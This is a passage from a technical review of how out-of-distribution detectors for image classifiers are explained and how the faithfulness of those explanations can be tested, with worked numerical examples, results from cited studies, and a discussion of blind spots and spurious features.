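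The shared features may explain the *label* better, since detecting a fox's face and back in a stone could lead a network to label it "fox". But the display selects features by how present they are, and a feature can be present and still lower the label's score, as the keyboard keys did for the remote control. CRP can measure how much each feature contributed to the "fox" score. If the background stones contributed almost nothing, or a negative amount, they would not explain the label, even though the neighbours also contain them.

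A display of differences would address the warning more directly. For each neighbour, it could list the features that add most to the distance and show whether each is too strong or too weak in the input, much as PCX does with prototypes.

### Do the two cases show a bias?

Many photographs of tench probably show someone holding the fish, and a classifier could learn to use this. But two neighbours chosen because they resemble the input cannot show how common such photographs are.

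The maps also do not show what the classifier would do without these features. Sevillano and colleagues did not remove the stones or the person and run the classifier again. Such a test can change the conclusion. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the features that responded to a watermark on a picture of a safe, the network became less confident but still recognised the safe. The classifier might likewise recognise the tench without the man, or call the central stone a fox on a plain background.

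The two examples were also chosen to demonstrate the display, so they cannot show how often it reveals a real bias or suggests a false one. They give a developer good reason to investigate, but a user who reported every such background feature as a bias could often be wrong.

Deleting a suspicious feature could also do harm. A feature that responds to stones, for example, is useful for recognising ImageNet's stone wall class. Neighbours from every class, as in the display by Stoica and colleagues, might show that the picture is closer to stone walls than to foxes. In that case, the classifier may have confused two classes it knows rather than learned a link between foxes and stones, and the two errors would need different corrections.

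### Detectors built around prototypes

Some researchers build typical examples or patterns into the detector, so the explanation describes what the detector used. In *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification*, Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) identify visual patterns that recur within each class and build a detector from them. Their method works with an existing classifier and needs no OOD examples.

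In *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025) train a new network instead. It compresses each image into a vector, chooses the class with the nearest prototype and reconstructs the image from the vector. The network should place a familiar image near a prototype and reconstruct it accurately. The detector puts a distance-based score and the reconstruction error on a common scale and, in the main tests, uses the higher of the two as the novelty score.

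They tested the detector on objects filmed from a commuter train. They trained the network to tell people from trains. For OOD inputs, they used about 5,000 image sections that showed neither. The network classified 99.5% of the in-distribution images correctly, and the detector reached an AUROC of 88.8%. The images in this dataset are quite similar to one another, which makes it easier to represent each class with a single prototype.

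The same design did much worse on varied images. On CIFAR-100, it classified only 48.8% of the familiar images correctly, compared with 77.1% for an ordinary network. Its near-OOD AUROC was 65.3% on CIFAR-100 and 69.6% on ImageNet, compared with 79.9% and 80.8% for the k-nearest-neighbour detector. A developer who replaces an ordinary classifier with this one to get a better explanation may therefore lose a lot of accuracy.

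The network can turn its prototypes back into pictures, so a user can see what it treats as a typical train or person. These pictures are recognisable for the railway data and for handwritten digits, but less so for CIFAR-10. When the network reconstructed pictures of background, the results often resembled a person, and its reconstructions of train stations often resembled a train. A user can compare such a picture with its reconstruction to see which class the network associated with it and what did not fit.

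Even here, the visible prototypes can give a wrong idea of the score. The version with the best railway result uses the class probability as its distance-based score, which depends on how much closer the input is to one prototype than to the other. With Orglmeister and colleagues' settings, an input 2 units from the train prototype and 4 from the person prototype has a 95% probability of being a train. At 20 and 22 units, the probability is almost 100%, so this part of the detector would score the more distant input as *more* familiar. The detector then has to rely on the reconstruction error, which comes from a separate, pretrained network and is not explained by the prototypes.

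## How can one check that an explanation matches the detector?

A display of prototypes or heatmaps can look convincing and still leave out much of what determined the novelty score. Users cannot see this from the display, but developers can test for it by changing the network, the stored examples or the input and checking whether the explanation or the score responds as it should. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that measures of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation, partly because they test different claims about the model. Developers therefore need to know which claim each check could refute.

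### Randomising the network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, all at once, progressively through the layers, or in a single layer, and makes the map again. If the map stays the same, it cannot show what the network learned. An edge detector, for example, would mark the outline of a stone whatever the weights were.

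In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) applied the test to nearest training examples. They ranked the training examples by similarity to an input, once with a trained classifier and once with a randomised one, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. Distances in the last hidden layer passed, with correlations close to zero. Distances between raw inputs failed with a correlation of 1, because they don't use the network. Distances over all the hidden layers together also failed, with correlations above 0.7 on two of the six datasets. These results favour the last-layer neighbours that many distance-based detectors use. But D2Neighbors compares pixels, so neighbours in pixel space are the right explanation for its decisions even though they fail the test.

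Passing the randomisation test is only weak evidence that a map matches the detector. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that a map can score well just because it contains random noise, which differs each time. Randomising only the top layers also leaves some activity in the network almost unchanged, so a low-noise map, such as one made with LRP, may rightly still resemble the original to some extent. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results also depend on the task and the data.

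The classifier's label and the novelty score behind an OOD warning usually both depend on the weights, so a heatmap of the evidence for "fox" could pass the test while explaining the label instead of the warning.

### Removing the displayed neighbours

One can test whether the displayed neighbours contributed to the score by deleting them from the detector's stored examples and recomputing the score without retraining the network. If the score doesn't change at all, the neighbours did not contribute to it.

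A change in the score is harder to interpret, because removing *any* two of the k nearest examples has the same effect in a k-nearest-neighbour detector. In the earlier example with k = 3, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.55 whichever two of the three nearest images one removes. The check can therefore confirm that the displayed images were among the k nearest, but not that they were the very nearest.

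If k is as large as 1,000, removing two images would barely change the score, even if the display shows the right ones. As a control, one can remove two stored examples at random. This should not change the score, because nearly all stored examples lie beyond the k-th neighbour.

### Why masking is unreliable

The most common check on a heatmap is to remove the parts it highlights and recompute the output. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, studied two versions of this check on text classifiers:

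- Comprehensiveness removes the highlighted words. If they mattered, the classifier's confidence in its original answer should fall a lot.
- Sufficiency keeps only the highlighted words. If they were enough for the answer, confidence should fall very little.

Both versions run the classifier on texts with missing words, which are unlike the texts it was trained on. Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but that the model's response to such texts also depends on chance factors such as its random starting weights. Their example is a classifier that judges the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a "mask" symbol always produces the same input, which never occurred in training, so the data did not teach the model how to respond to it.

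How one removes words also affects the drop in accuracy. On one sentiment dataset, a classifier's accuracy fell by up to 10.45 points more when the researchers replaced the words' vectors with zeros than when they replaced the same words with the mask symbol.

The same problem occurs with images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical classifier whose predictions shifted towards "healthy" when researchers masked unimportant regions, even though the tumour was still visible.

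The problem is worse with an OOD detector because its output measures how unusual the input is. Kauffmann and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that destroying a pixel may make an outlier more of an outlier. Suppose a picture has a novelty score of 10, and a strange object contributes 6 of it. Suppose also that a grey square adds 8 wherever it is placed. Covering the object changes the score to 10 − 6 + 8 = 12. A developer who expected the score to fall might conclude that a heatmap highlighting the object was wrong, but covering a patch of background that contributes nothing would raise the score further, to 18.

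Comparing the highlighted region with random regions of the same size would solve the problem in this example. In practice, the comparison is only approximate, because a grey square probably adds less to the score when it covers a grey stone than when it covers a fox's face.

### Can better replacements solve the masking problem?

Hase and colleagues suggest making masked inputs familiar to the classifier. For every training text, they added a copy with most of the words removed and trained the classifier on both. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

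The new training also changed the results of the checks. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the researchers searched through random sets of words for the one that best preserved the classifier's confidence. With ordinary training, the classifier was about 1.5 points more confident on the best sets than on the full text, but with the new training it was about 15 points less confident. Some of the apparent success of the original explanations therefore came from the classifier's odd response to incomplete text.

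Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their training may not remove every effect of the random starting weights. The training also has to happen before the check, so the method cannot test a model that is already in use. It might also make an OOD detector worse at detecting unusual images, because a network that learns to treat masked images as familiar may also become less sensitive to other unusual ones.

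Another approach is to replace the highlighted part with something normal. Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, did this for a detector that listens for faults in an industrial wood planer. The detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce recordings of normal operation, and its novelty score is the reconstruction error. They replaced the highlighted parts of a recording with the network's own reconstruction of them and computed

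faithfulness = 1 − (error after replacement / error before replacement)

If the error falls from 10 to 6, the result is 0.4. Elrashid and colleagues set negative results to zero, which hides cases where the replacement made the recording seem more anomalous. Replacing a part that didn't matter might also lower the error, since the network can probably reproduce its own output quite well. This measure therefore also needs a comparison with random parts.

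Generative models can make more realistic replacements. *AR-Pro* (2024) repairs the anomalous region of an image and requires the anomaly score to fall overall and in that region, without rising much elsewhere. Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, generate several altered versions of an anomaly that the detector accepts as normal. Such a repair shows one change that would lower the score, but there may be others, and the generator may change more than the feature in question. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the replacements that remove information most effectively also make images unusual faster, and that filling the gap with a generative model does not solve this problem.

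D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, combined generated replacements with a random control to study detectors that look for crimes and accidents in video. One model summarised each video as a graph of people or objects, their actions and the outcomes. A second model used this graph to rebuild the detector's input features from noisy versions of the originals. On one set of surveillance videos, rebuilding with the complete graph lowered the AUROC of six detectors by at most 0.3 points. Removing the chains of events that led to outcomes lowered it by 4.2 to 6.8 points, while removing the same number of random items changed it by less than 1.5 points in either direction. The random removals altered the features about as much, so the size of the alteration does not explain the difference.

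However, the result depended on how they trained the graph model and the generator. In the main experiment, they trained only the graph model to separate the complete graph from one without the outcome chains. When they also trained the generator to exaggerate this contrast, random removals did more damage than targeted ones for four of the six detectors. When they trained neither model on this contrast, both kinds of removal had small and similar effects. The method also cannot check the explanation of a single warning, because it measures changes in AUROC across a whole dataset.

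Kauffmann and colleagues remove features without using replacement pixels. Their detector compares an input with stored training examples, so they set a feature's differences from all the examples to zero and recompute the score. Removing a feature this way can never make the input more novel. On CIFAR-10 images, the score fell faster when they removed features in the order given by their heatmaps than in the order given by sensitivity analysis, an edge detector or several other baselines.

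The earlier D2Neighbors example shows a limit of this check. Setting the differences on feature 1 to zero lowers the score from 5.23 to 1.36, and doing the same for feature 2 lowers it to 1.13, so the check ranks feature 2 slightly higher. Yet the map correctly gives feature 1 92% of the current score. Also, no real input could have zero differences on feature 1, because its value would have to equal both 1 and 3, the values in the two training examples.

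A masking test compares only outputs, so even when the score falls as expected, the detector may have used a different internal calculation on the altered input. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) makes this point about classifiers, whose confidence researchers can raise with black images that have no content.

### How much of the detector do the concepts capture?

Choi and colleagues test a set of concepts by running the detector on nothing else. Each concept is a direction in the classifier's feature space, and an image's concept score measures how strongly its features point in that direction. The test works as follows:

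1. Compute the image's features at one layer and reduce them to concept scores.
2. Use a small extra network to reconstruct the features from these scores.
3. Run the rest of the classifier and the detector on the reconstructed features.
4. Compare the detector's AUROC with its original AUROC.

They call the result *detection completeness*:

completeness = (AUROC with concepts − 50%) / (original AUROC − 50%)

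Subtracting 50% removes the AUROC a random detector would achieve. If AUROC falls from 90% to 80%, completeness is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 75%. Classification completeness is the corresponding measure for the classifier's accuracy.

A second measure, *concept separability*, shows whether the concept scores differ between the images the detector accepts and those it flags. It is

(μ_out − μ_in)ᵀ S⁻¹ (μ_out − μ_in)

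where μ_out and μ_in are the average concept scores of flagged and accepted images, and S describes the spread within the two groups. With a single concept, suppose the averages are 3 and 8. The squared difference is 25, so separability is 0.5 if the total squared spread is 50, but only 0.1 if it is 250. A user can more easily see why the detector flagged an image if the two groups barely overlap.

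Choi and colleagues learned 100 concepts for a classifier of 50 kinds of animals. An earlier method had learned concepts that preserve only the classifier's accuracy. They added three aims: to reconstruct the features accurately, to reproduce the detector's score for each image and to increase separability. They tested five detectors, including ODIN and Generalized ODIN, which build on the highest class probability. These are the results with photographs of places as OOD inputs:

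| Detector | Classification completeness, earlier method | Detection completeness, earlier method | Classification completeness, new method | Detection completeness, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 97.7% | 77.4% | 98.4% | 96.0% |
| ODIN | 97.7% | 74.2% | 99.1% | 97.3% |
| Generalized ODIN | 98.8% | 76.9% | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| Energy | 97.7% | 67.1% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
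| Mahalanobis | 99.0% | 71.5% | 99.2% | 96.1% |

Concepts that explain a classifier well can explain its detector poorly. The earlier method's concepts preserve almost all of the classifier's accuracy but much less of the detectors' performance. On pictures of textures, the earlier concepts had a detection completeness of 56% to 62%, compared with 94% to 95% for the new ones.

This is plausible because the novelty score can change while the label stays the same. If the class scores for fox, wolf and dog change from 10, 4 and 3 to 7, 4 and 3, the label is still "fox". But the Energy detector, which combines all the class scores, would give the image a higher novelty score.

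Separability also improved for all five detectors, but the exact size of the improvement is unclear. Choi and colleagues report separability relative to the earlier method. On the photographs of places, the new concepts scored 1.8 to 2.8, which would mean an improvement of 180% to 280% for the median class. By the same formula, the earlier method should score zero against itself, but its reported scores are 0.4 to 0.7. The aims can conflict. For Energy, adding the separability aim reduced detection completeness from 96.5% to 94.3%, and giving it too much weight made the concepts harder to interpret.

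Two detectors can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes, so high detection completeness does not show that the detector makes the same decision on every image. Choi and colleagues therefore also train the concepts to reproduce individual scores. Completeness also measures all the concepts together, while their displays show only the five most important for a class. A developer could check a display more directly by computing completeness with just those five.

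The method needs some OOD images to learn the concepts. Choi and colleagues used 30,000 everyday photographs without any of the 50 animals. When they used distorted versions of the training images instead, detection completeness for Energy on the photographs of places was 94.0%, almost the same as with the everyday photographs. This makes the method easier to use when no suitable OOD images are available.

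### Is an explanation faithful if it names the right defect?

*Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* describes a detector for two kinds of product defect. A structural defect is local damage, such as a scratch, while a logical defect breaks a rule, such as how many screws belong in a bag. The detector also reports which kind it found, and this label was correct for 73.8% of defects on average, ranging from 52.9% for boxes of pushpins to 81.5% for breakfast boxes. The paper presents this as evidence that the explanations are largely faithful.

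The figure measures whether the explanation is correct about the product, not the detector. Suppose the detector flags a scratched product only because it miscounted the parts. The faithful explanation, "logical", would count as an error, and the unfaithful one, "structural", would count as correct.

The explanation can diverge from the detector's score because the two are calculated differently. Five components each produce a score, scaled so that 1 is near the top of the normal range. The detector takes the sixth root of the sum of the component scores' sixth powers. The explanation instead uses the amount by which each component score exceeds 1, and compares the three logical components with the two structural ones.

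Suppose the three logical components score 1.4 each and the two structural ones score 2.0 and 1.0. An explanation that adds up the amounts above 1 gets 1.2 for logical and 1.0 for structural, so it reports a logical defect. But the structural components contribute 65 of the 87.6 points in the sum of sixth powers, or 74%. Removing the logical components would lower the final score only from 2.11 to 2.01, while removing the structural ones would lower it to 1.68.

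Recomputing the score in this way for each flagged product would test whether its explanation is faithful. The paper removes components but reports only the effect on AUROC across the dataset. Without the component that counts parts, AUROC for logical defects fell from 89.0% to 85.6%. This shows that counting helps to detect logical defects in general, but it doesn't show whether the explanation of any particular warning is faithful.

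An explanation can also match the detector but miss what actually makes an input unusual. Kauffmann and colleagues trained detectors on images with a familiar digit on the left and nothing on the right, then changed both sides. The map for their own detector correctly marked both sides. The map for a simpler detector, which compares each pixel with its average and usual variation, largely missed the left side. That map divided the simpler detector's score exactly among the pixels, so the error came from the detector.

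Elrashid and colleagues measured agreement with experts separately from faithfulness to the detector. A sensitivity map best matched the times that experts had marked as faulty, while a map of the reconstruction error did best on the faithfulness measure. However, one version of this measure replaced only segments that overlapped with the experts' marks, so it also partly measured agreement with the experts.

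Some researchers use "faithfulness" to mean that an explanation describes the image correctly. *AnomalyJev* (2026), which evaluates written explanations of image anomalies, ranks one model first on faithfulness largely because its template-based answers rarely contain details that can be checked and found wrong. A developer would learn little from that ranking about how the detector reached its score.

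## Does a faithful explanation justify the decision?

Even when an explanation correctly reports how the detector reached its score, the user still has to decide whether to disregard the classifier's label. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) draws on law to distinguish an explanation, which names the main factors that led to a decision, from a justification, which also gives reasons why the decision is right. Developers of expert systems faced the same problem decades ago. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), many early systems explained themselves by putting their rules into words. This proved inadequate, so developers began to add arguments for each decision. The review warns that relying too heavily on such arguments can turn explanation into persuasion.

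For a distance-based detector, a faithful explanation shows that an input is far from the training examples in feature space. To conclude that the input is novel, the user also needs to know that distant inputs usually come from outside the training distribution. To conclude that the label is wrong, the user needs to know that the classifier usually mislabels such inputs. An explanation of a single case can't show either of these facts, because they depend on how the system performs on many inputs.

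### The case for justification

The best argument for these displays is that they let users apply knowledge the network lacks. A user can do little with a bare score except accept or ignore it. Neighbours and heatmaps connect the score to things like fences, stones and scanners, which the user can judge. A person could use them to overrule PCX's flag on the ostrich, and Sevillano and colleagues want STOOD-X to let users do the same.

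This could help a lot where most flags are false alarms. In the earlier example, only 8 of 57 flags were correct. If users dismissed 39 of the 49 false alarms and one correct flag, 7 of the remaining 17 flags would be correct, raising the share of correct flags from 14% to 41%. These success rates are invented, and experiments are needed to find out whether people come close to them.

Neighbours also show what the training set contains, which users can't see from the input alone. A clinician can see that a scan is unusually dark but may not know whether the training set included dark scans. If even the closest training scans are bright, the clinician has reason to think that the network wasn't trained on scans this dark. The justification then comes from both the display and the clinician's own knowledge, and it works only if the display shows the relevant difference.

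### Blind spots shared by the detector and its explanation

The detector and its explanation use the same feature space, so a difference that the network doesn't represent is missing from both. Consider a simplified version of the retinal classifier that distinguishes normal eyes from eyes with abnormal vessel growth. Suppose three numbers describe a scan, and the network has learned to ignore the number of deposits because the training scans contained none:

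| Scan | Vessel growth | Brightness | Deposits | Internal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal eye from the training set | 1 | 5 | 0 | (1, 5) |
| New eye with drusen | 1 | 5 | 6 | (1, 5) |

The scans are 6 units apart as inputs but 0 units apart in feature space. The classifier labels the new eye "normal", and the eye's nearest neighbour is a normal eye at distance zero. An LRP heatmap assigns no relevance to the deposits because their weight in the network is zero. These outputs are all faithful to the network. A clinician might count the label, the distance, the neighbour and the heatmap as four separate signs that the eye is healthy, but all four come from the same two numbers.

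A clinician who looked at the scan might notice the deposits and object to the decision, but STOOD-X might never prompt them to look. Sevillano and colleagues consider explanations most valuable when the detector flags an input or accepts it with low confidence, and it would probably accept this scan with high confidence.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) explains why training can produce such blind spots when all the training images come from one domain, such as satellite pictures or tissue slides. In its linear model, each input is the sum of a class signal and variation unrelated to the class. Training favours accurate labels and small weights, so the best solution keeps the class signal and gives the unrelated variation a weight of zero. An input that differs from the training data only in that variation then has almost the same features as a training input.

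Real networks showed a similar pattern. On six of eight image collections, the features varied along roughly as many directions as there were classes, although each feature vector had 2,048 coordinates. In 28 of 30 tests on these six collections, OOD images had a larger share of their signal in the remaining directions than familiar images did, but the differences were too small to affect distances much.

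Li and colleagues found that detectors also fail to use informative differences in networks trained on ImageNet. When they used OOD images to select the most informative directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one OOD dataset could hurt detection on another, so a developer who doesn't know which OOD inputs the model will receive cannot choose the right directions in advance.

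A faithful explanation also gives little weight to a difference that barely affects the score. Suppose the score is a squared distance, the sum of 100 squared differences that each average 1 for familiar inputs. The total is then about 100 and, if the differences are independent and normally distributed, typically varies by about 14. If a new object adds 3 to the total, the score hardly changes, and a faithful map attributes about 3% of the score to the object. A user who wanted to find the object would be better off with an unfaithful map that gave it more weight.

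### Is distance the right quantity?

Li and colleagues go further and argue that OOD detectors answer the wrong questions. A distance-based detector measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and other detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign. Neither is the same as asking whether the input came from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are

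P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [P(OOD) / P(ID)]

The training data provide information only about p(x | ID), which is how common inputs like x are among familiar ones. The odds that x is OOD also depend on how common inputs like x are among OOD inputs, and on how often OOD inputs arrive.

In one of their examples, familiar inputs are numbers spread around 0, and OOD inputs are numbers spread equally widely around 2. A detector that uses the exact distribution of the familiar inputs, and flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, has an AUROC of 86%. One that flags only large positive numbers has an AUROC of 92%. The difference comes from inputs like −3, which are rare among familiar inputs but even rarer among OOD ones. The explanation that −3 is far from the training data would be true, but it would be a bad reason to call the input novel.

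Nearest-neighbour detectors have the same problem with inputs that are familiar but rare. Li and colleagues imagine a training set of 10,000 dogs from 1,000 breeds and 10,000 cats from 10 breeds, so there are 10 dogs of each dog breed and 1,000 cats of each cat breed. With k = 50, a dog's score depends on its distance to a dog of another breed, while a cat's can depend on its distance to a cat of its own breed. The detector may therefore flag ordinary dogs as OOD. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that whether a new breed of dog should count as OOD depends on the user's purpose.

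They also tested detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the classifier's uncertainty about them is justified even though they are familiar. The detectors separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. The detectors also did little better than guessing on pictures of striped textures, which are OOD but on which the classifier was about as confident as on ImageNet photographs. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, a detector based on the highest class probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

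Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier helped only when the OOD images resembled the "anything else" images used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines or keyboards than like cups.

An input can be correctly flagged as novel and still have the right label, as the brightened photographs showed. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes measures that jointly assess how well a system detects OOD inputs and how well it predicts the classifier's own errors.

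### Replies to the critique

One possible reply is that detectors work better than the critique suggests. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) uses 56 models and 21 detection methods to examine the claim that detectors succeed mainly by separating OOD inputs from familiar inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Some combinations of model and detector were close to guessing when separating OOD inputs from *misclassified* familiar ones, but well-matched combinations could do it. Some scores therefore contain information about novelty beyond the classifier's difficulty with an input. A developer would have to check whether this is true of the model and detector in use.

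Faulty tests can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) investigates a detector with an AUROC of 32.6% on a set of scanned documents. The test treated memos as OOD, but the network had trained on memos and the detector used them as examples of familiar documents. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

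Balachandran describes this finding as complementary to the critique, and the corrected tests partly support it. In one test, the unseen class was messages from a Mac hardware newsgroup. Detectors trained without OOD examples had AUROCs of 51% to 60%, while a linear classifier trained on labelled in-distribution and OOD examples reached 88%. The information needed to separate the two was available, but the detectors could not isolate the relevant differences.

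Li and colleagues use a similar linear classifier to estimate the error that no feature-based detector can avoid. Even with the largest network they tested, this error was more than 5% on a difficult OOD dataset. They call the error "irreducible", which is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that distances capture. For example, if the familiar inputs form a ring and the OOD inputs lie in the middle, no straight line separates them, but a nearest-neighbour detector could.

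Distance can be evidence of novelty even though, as the critique shows, the two are different. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the detector is right about the kinds of input it will receive. Measuring its error rate on such inputs would do more to justify a warning than explaining the score in more detail.

### To question or to justify?

*Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) divides research on explanations into two cultures. "BLUE" explanations are for users such as patients and bank customers. They should be easy to understand, and they serve aims such as trust, ethics and legal rights. "RED" explanations are for developers, who use them to explore a model and to find and fix its faults. These can be complex but must be faithful to the model.

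Biecek and Samek ask for methods that question models in addition to methods that justify decisions, although their paper's title seems to reject justification. They think researchers have neglected methods that question models. They also reject the assumption that explanations must aim to increase users' trust, and agree with critics that explanations can give lay users unwarranted trust in the system.

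Sevillano and colleagues cite this paper and place STOOD-X on the BLUE side. They say the display can "justify" the detector's decisions to a final user, but they also call it an "open question" to that user about whether to process the input. These descriptions are compatible if the user can really answer either way. Biecek and Samek note that a BLUE explanation can also help someone challenge a decision.

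Presenting the display as a question partly answers the objection, because the user can overrule a flag, which makes the display more than a defence of the score. This approach works less well for inputs that the detector accepts. In the drusen example, the input's features would match those of its nearest neighbour perfectly. The user would correctly answer yes to "Do these features match?" and be reassured, when they needed to ask what the features leave out.

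A heatmap can sometimes help with that question. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) describes an attempt to detect unfamiliar facial expressions with a network trained on unlabeled photographs. The heatmap showed little response around the mouth and eyebrows. Anyone who knows that expressions depend on these areas could suspect from the map that the detector would fail, as it did. This is questioning in Biecek and Samek's sense, and it relies on knowledge from outside the network. It would be harder for a clinician who did not know where signs of an unfamiliar disease appear.

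### Independent evidence

A developer could compare the input with the training data in the feature space of another network. Suppose two detectors each miss 25% of novel inputs. If their misses are independent, about 6% of novel inputs will get past both detectors, but if they miss the same inputs, 25% will. But if each detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, flagging an input when either detector does could wrongly flag nearly 10% of them.

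Yang, Kar and colleagues' results show how differently two networks can perform. They compared a network trained on each image collection's own classes with DINOv2, a general-purpose network that learned from a large and varied set of images. With the Mahalanobis detector, the average AUROCs over the eight collections were:

| Feature space | Images from other domains | Unseen classes from the same domain |
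|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the collection | 91.2% | 72.4% |
| DINOv2, without further training | 99.6% | 62.3% |

DINOv2 would be valuable for checking whether an image is a tissue slide, but poor for checking whether the slide shows an unknown type of tissue. If the nearest neighbours DINOv2 finds also looked reassuring, that would add little evidence against a new disease.

Yang, Yu and Desell prove a general version of this limit. Suppose an input has two independent parts, and a network learns a task that depends on only one of them. If the network keeps only the information the task requires, its features contain nothing about the other part, so no detector built on those features can detect a new class defined by that part. In their tests with unseen facial expressions, a nearest-neighbour detector on features learned without labels had an AUROC of 52.0%, compared with 70.8%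 for a detector that used an ordinary classifier's highest class probability. For unseen car models, the figures were 52.5% and 69.2%.

They also tested CLIPN, a detector based on a network trained on images and captions. With one scoring rule, it reached 81.1% on cars but only 44.2% on facial expressions. They attribute this to the captions, which often named a car's make and model but used words like "angry" for many things other than faces. A second network is therefore most useful when its training encouraged it to represent the relevant difference. Biecek and Samek recommend comparing models that perform equally well but work differently. Several copies of a classifier trained on the same labels might not differ enough, since the labels encourage all of them to ignore deposits.

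Metadata can provide evidence that does not depend on any feature space. If a scan comes from a scanner that the hospital installed after the training data were collected, the conditions are new even if the scan's distance to the nearest training example is zero. The scan's date can also be evidence because, as Yang, Yu and Desell point out, a set of disease images collected today cannot include diseases that appear later. But a new scanner does not show that the label is wrong, and a patient with an unknown disease may well be scanned on the old one.

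An expert can judge directly whether the label is right. A clinician who recognises drusen knows that "normal" is wrong, whatever the novelty score is. This judgement is most independent if the clinician examines the scan before seeing the label and the display, because afterwards they may look mainly at the areas the heatmap highlights. If the clinician doesn't recognise the condition either, another kind of examination may reveal more than further explanations of the same score. Such checks take time, so a hospital might reserve them for flagged scans, but it would then miss unflagged cases like the drusen example. The hospital could estimate how often the detector misses such cases by also sending an expert a random sample of accepted scans.

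## Have such explanations exposed spurious features?

In the drusen example, the network did not respond to a feature that mattered. Networks can also respond strongly to features that don't matter, such as a background or a printed label, and this can distort the novelty score. A familiar background can make a new object look close to the training data, and a harmless change of scanner or file processing can make a familiar object look far from it.

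Suppose a network represents pictures with two internal features, one for birds and one for water, and most training pictures of waterbirds have the values (4, 6). A boat on a lake has the values (1, 6), so it is 3 units from those pictures. A waterbird in a forest has the values (4, 0), so it is 6 units away. A detector with a threshold of 5 would accept the boat and flag the bird. A faithful explanation would show waterbirds as the boat's nearest neighbours and attribute the bird's whole distance to the missing water.

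### A familiar background can hide a new object

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, measured this effect with Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures that combine birds with land or water backgrounds. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds and varied how often the birds appeared on their usual background. They then tested the Energy detector on landscapes without birds and on unrelated images, such as house numbers:

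| Training birds on their usual background | FPR95, landscapes without birds | FPR95, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

At 50%, the background contains no information about the label, yet the detector accepted 60% of the empty landscapes. A shared background is therefore a problem even without a spurious correlation. The correlation seems to make the problem worse, but the rise from 60% to 74% is about as large as the usual variation between training runs. The rise for unrelated images is clearer.

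The classifier's labels show the correlation more directly. On average, it labelled 94% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 81% of the empty land scenes "landbird". In another test, where 83% of the grey-haired people in the training data were men, the classifier labelled 86.5% of bald men "grey hair".

Distance-based detectors did very well on unrelated images but not on images that shared backgrounds with the training data. With 70% of birds on their usual background, the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 0.8% for unrelated images and 69.4% for empty landscapes. A developer who tested it only on unrelated images would have missed this weakness.

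*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to five datasets. The k-nearest-neighbour detector reached an AUROC of 98.6% on Waterbirds but only 54.5% on the bald men. Fine-tuning a general-purpose network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for detectors that use internal features.

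Their own detector, SPROD, measures an image's distance to class prototypes. It finds the training images that a simple prototype classifier gets wrong and gives them their own prototypes. It assumes that many of these images share a spurious feature with another class. If 90 training waterbirds are at (4, 6) and 10 are at (4, 0), a single prototype would be at (4, 5.4). The forest bird would be 5.4 units from it and the boat only about 3.1. With a prototype for each group, the forest bird's distance falls to 0 and the boat's is 3, so the boat now looks more unusual than the bird. SPROD averaged 85.0% AUROC over the five datasets, compared with 80.3% for the nearest-neighbour detector, but reached only 61.6% on the bald men.

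*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) scores parts of an image separately because features computed from the whole image often mix the object with its background.

### A harmless change can look like novelty

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, studied rulers in photographs of skin and written annotations on breast ultrasound images. Neither is useful for the diagnosis. They trained classifiers on images without these marks and tested detectors on 478 images with them. For the ultrasound images and one of the networks, the results were:

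| Detector | AUROC for finding annotated images | AUROC for finding wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.1% | 52.7% |
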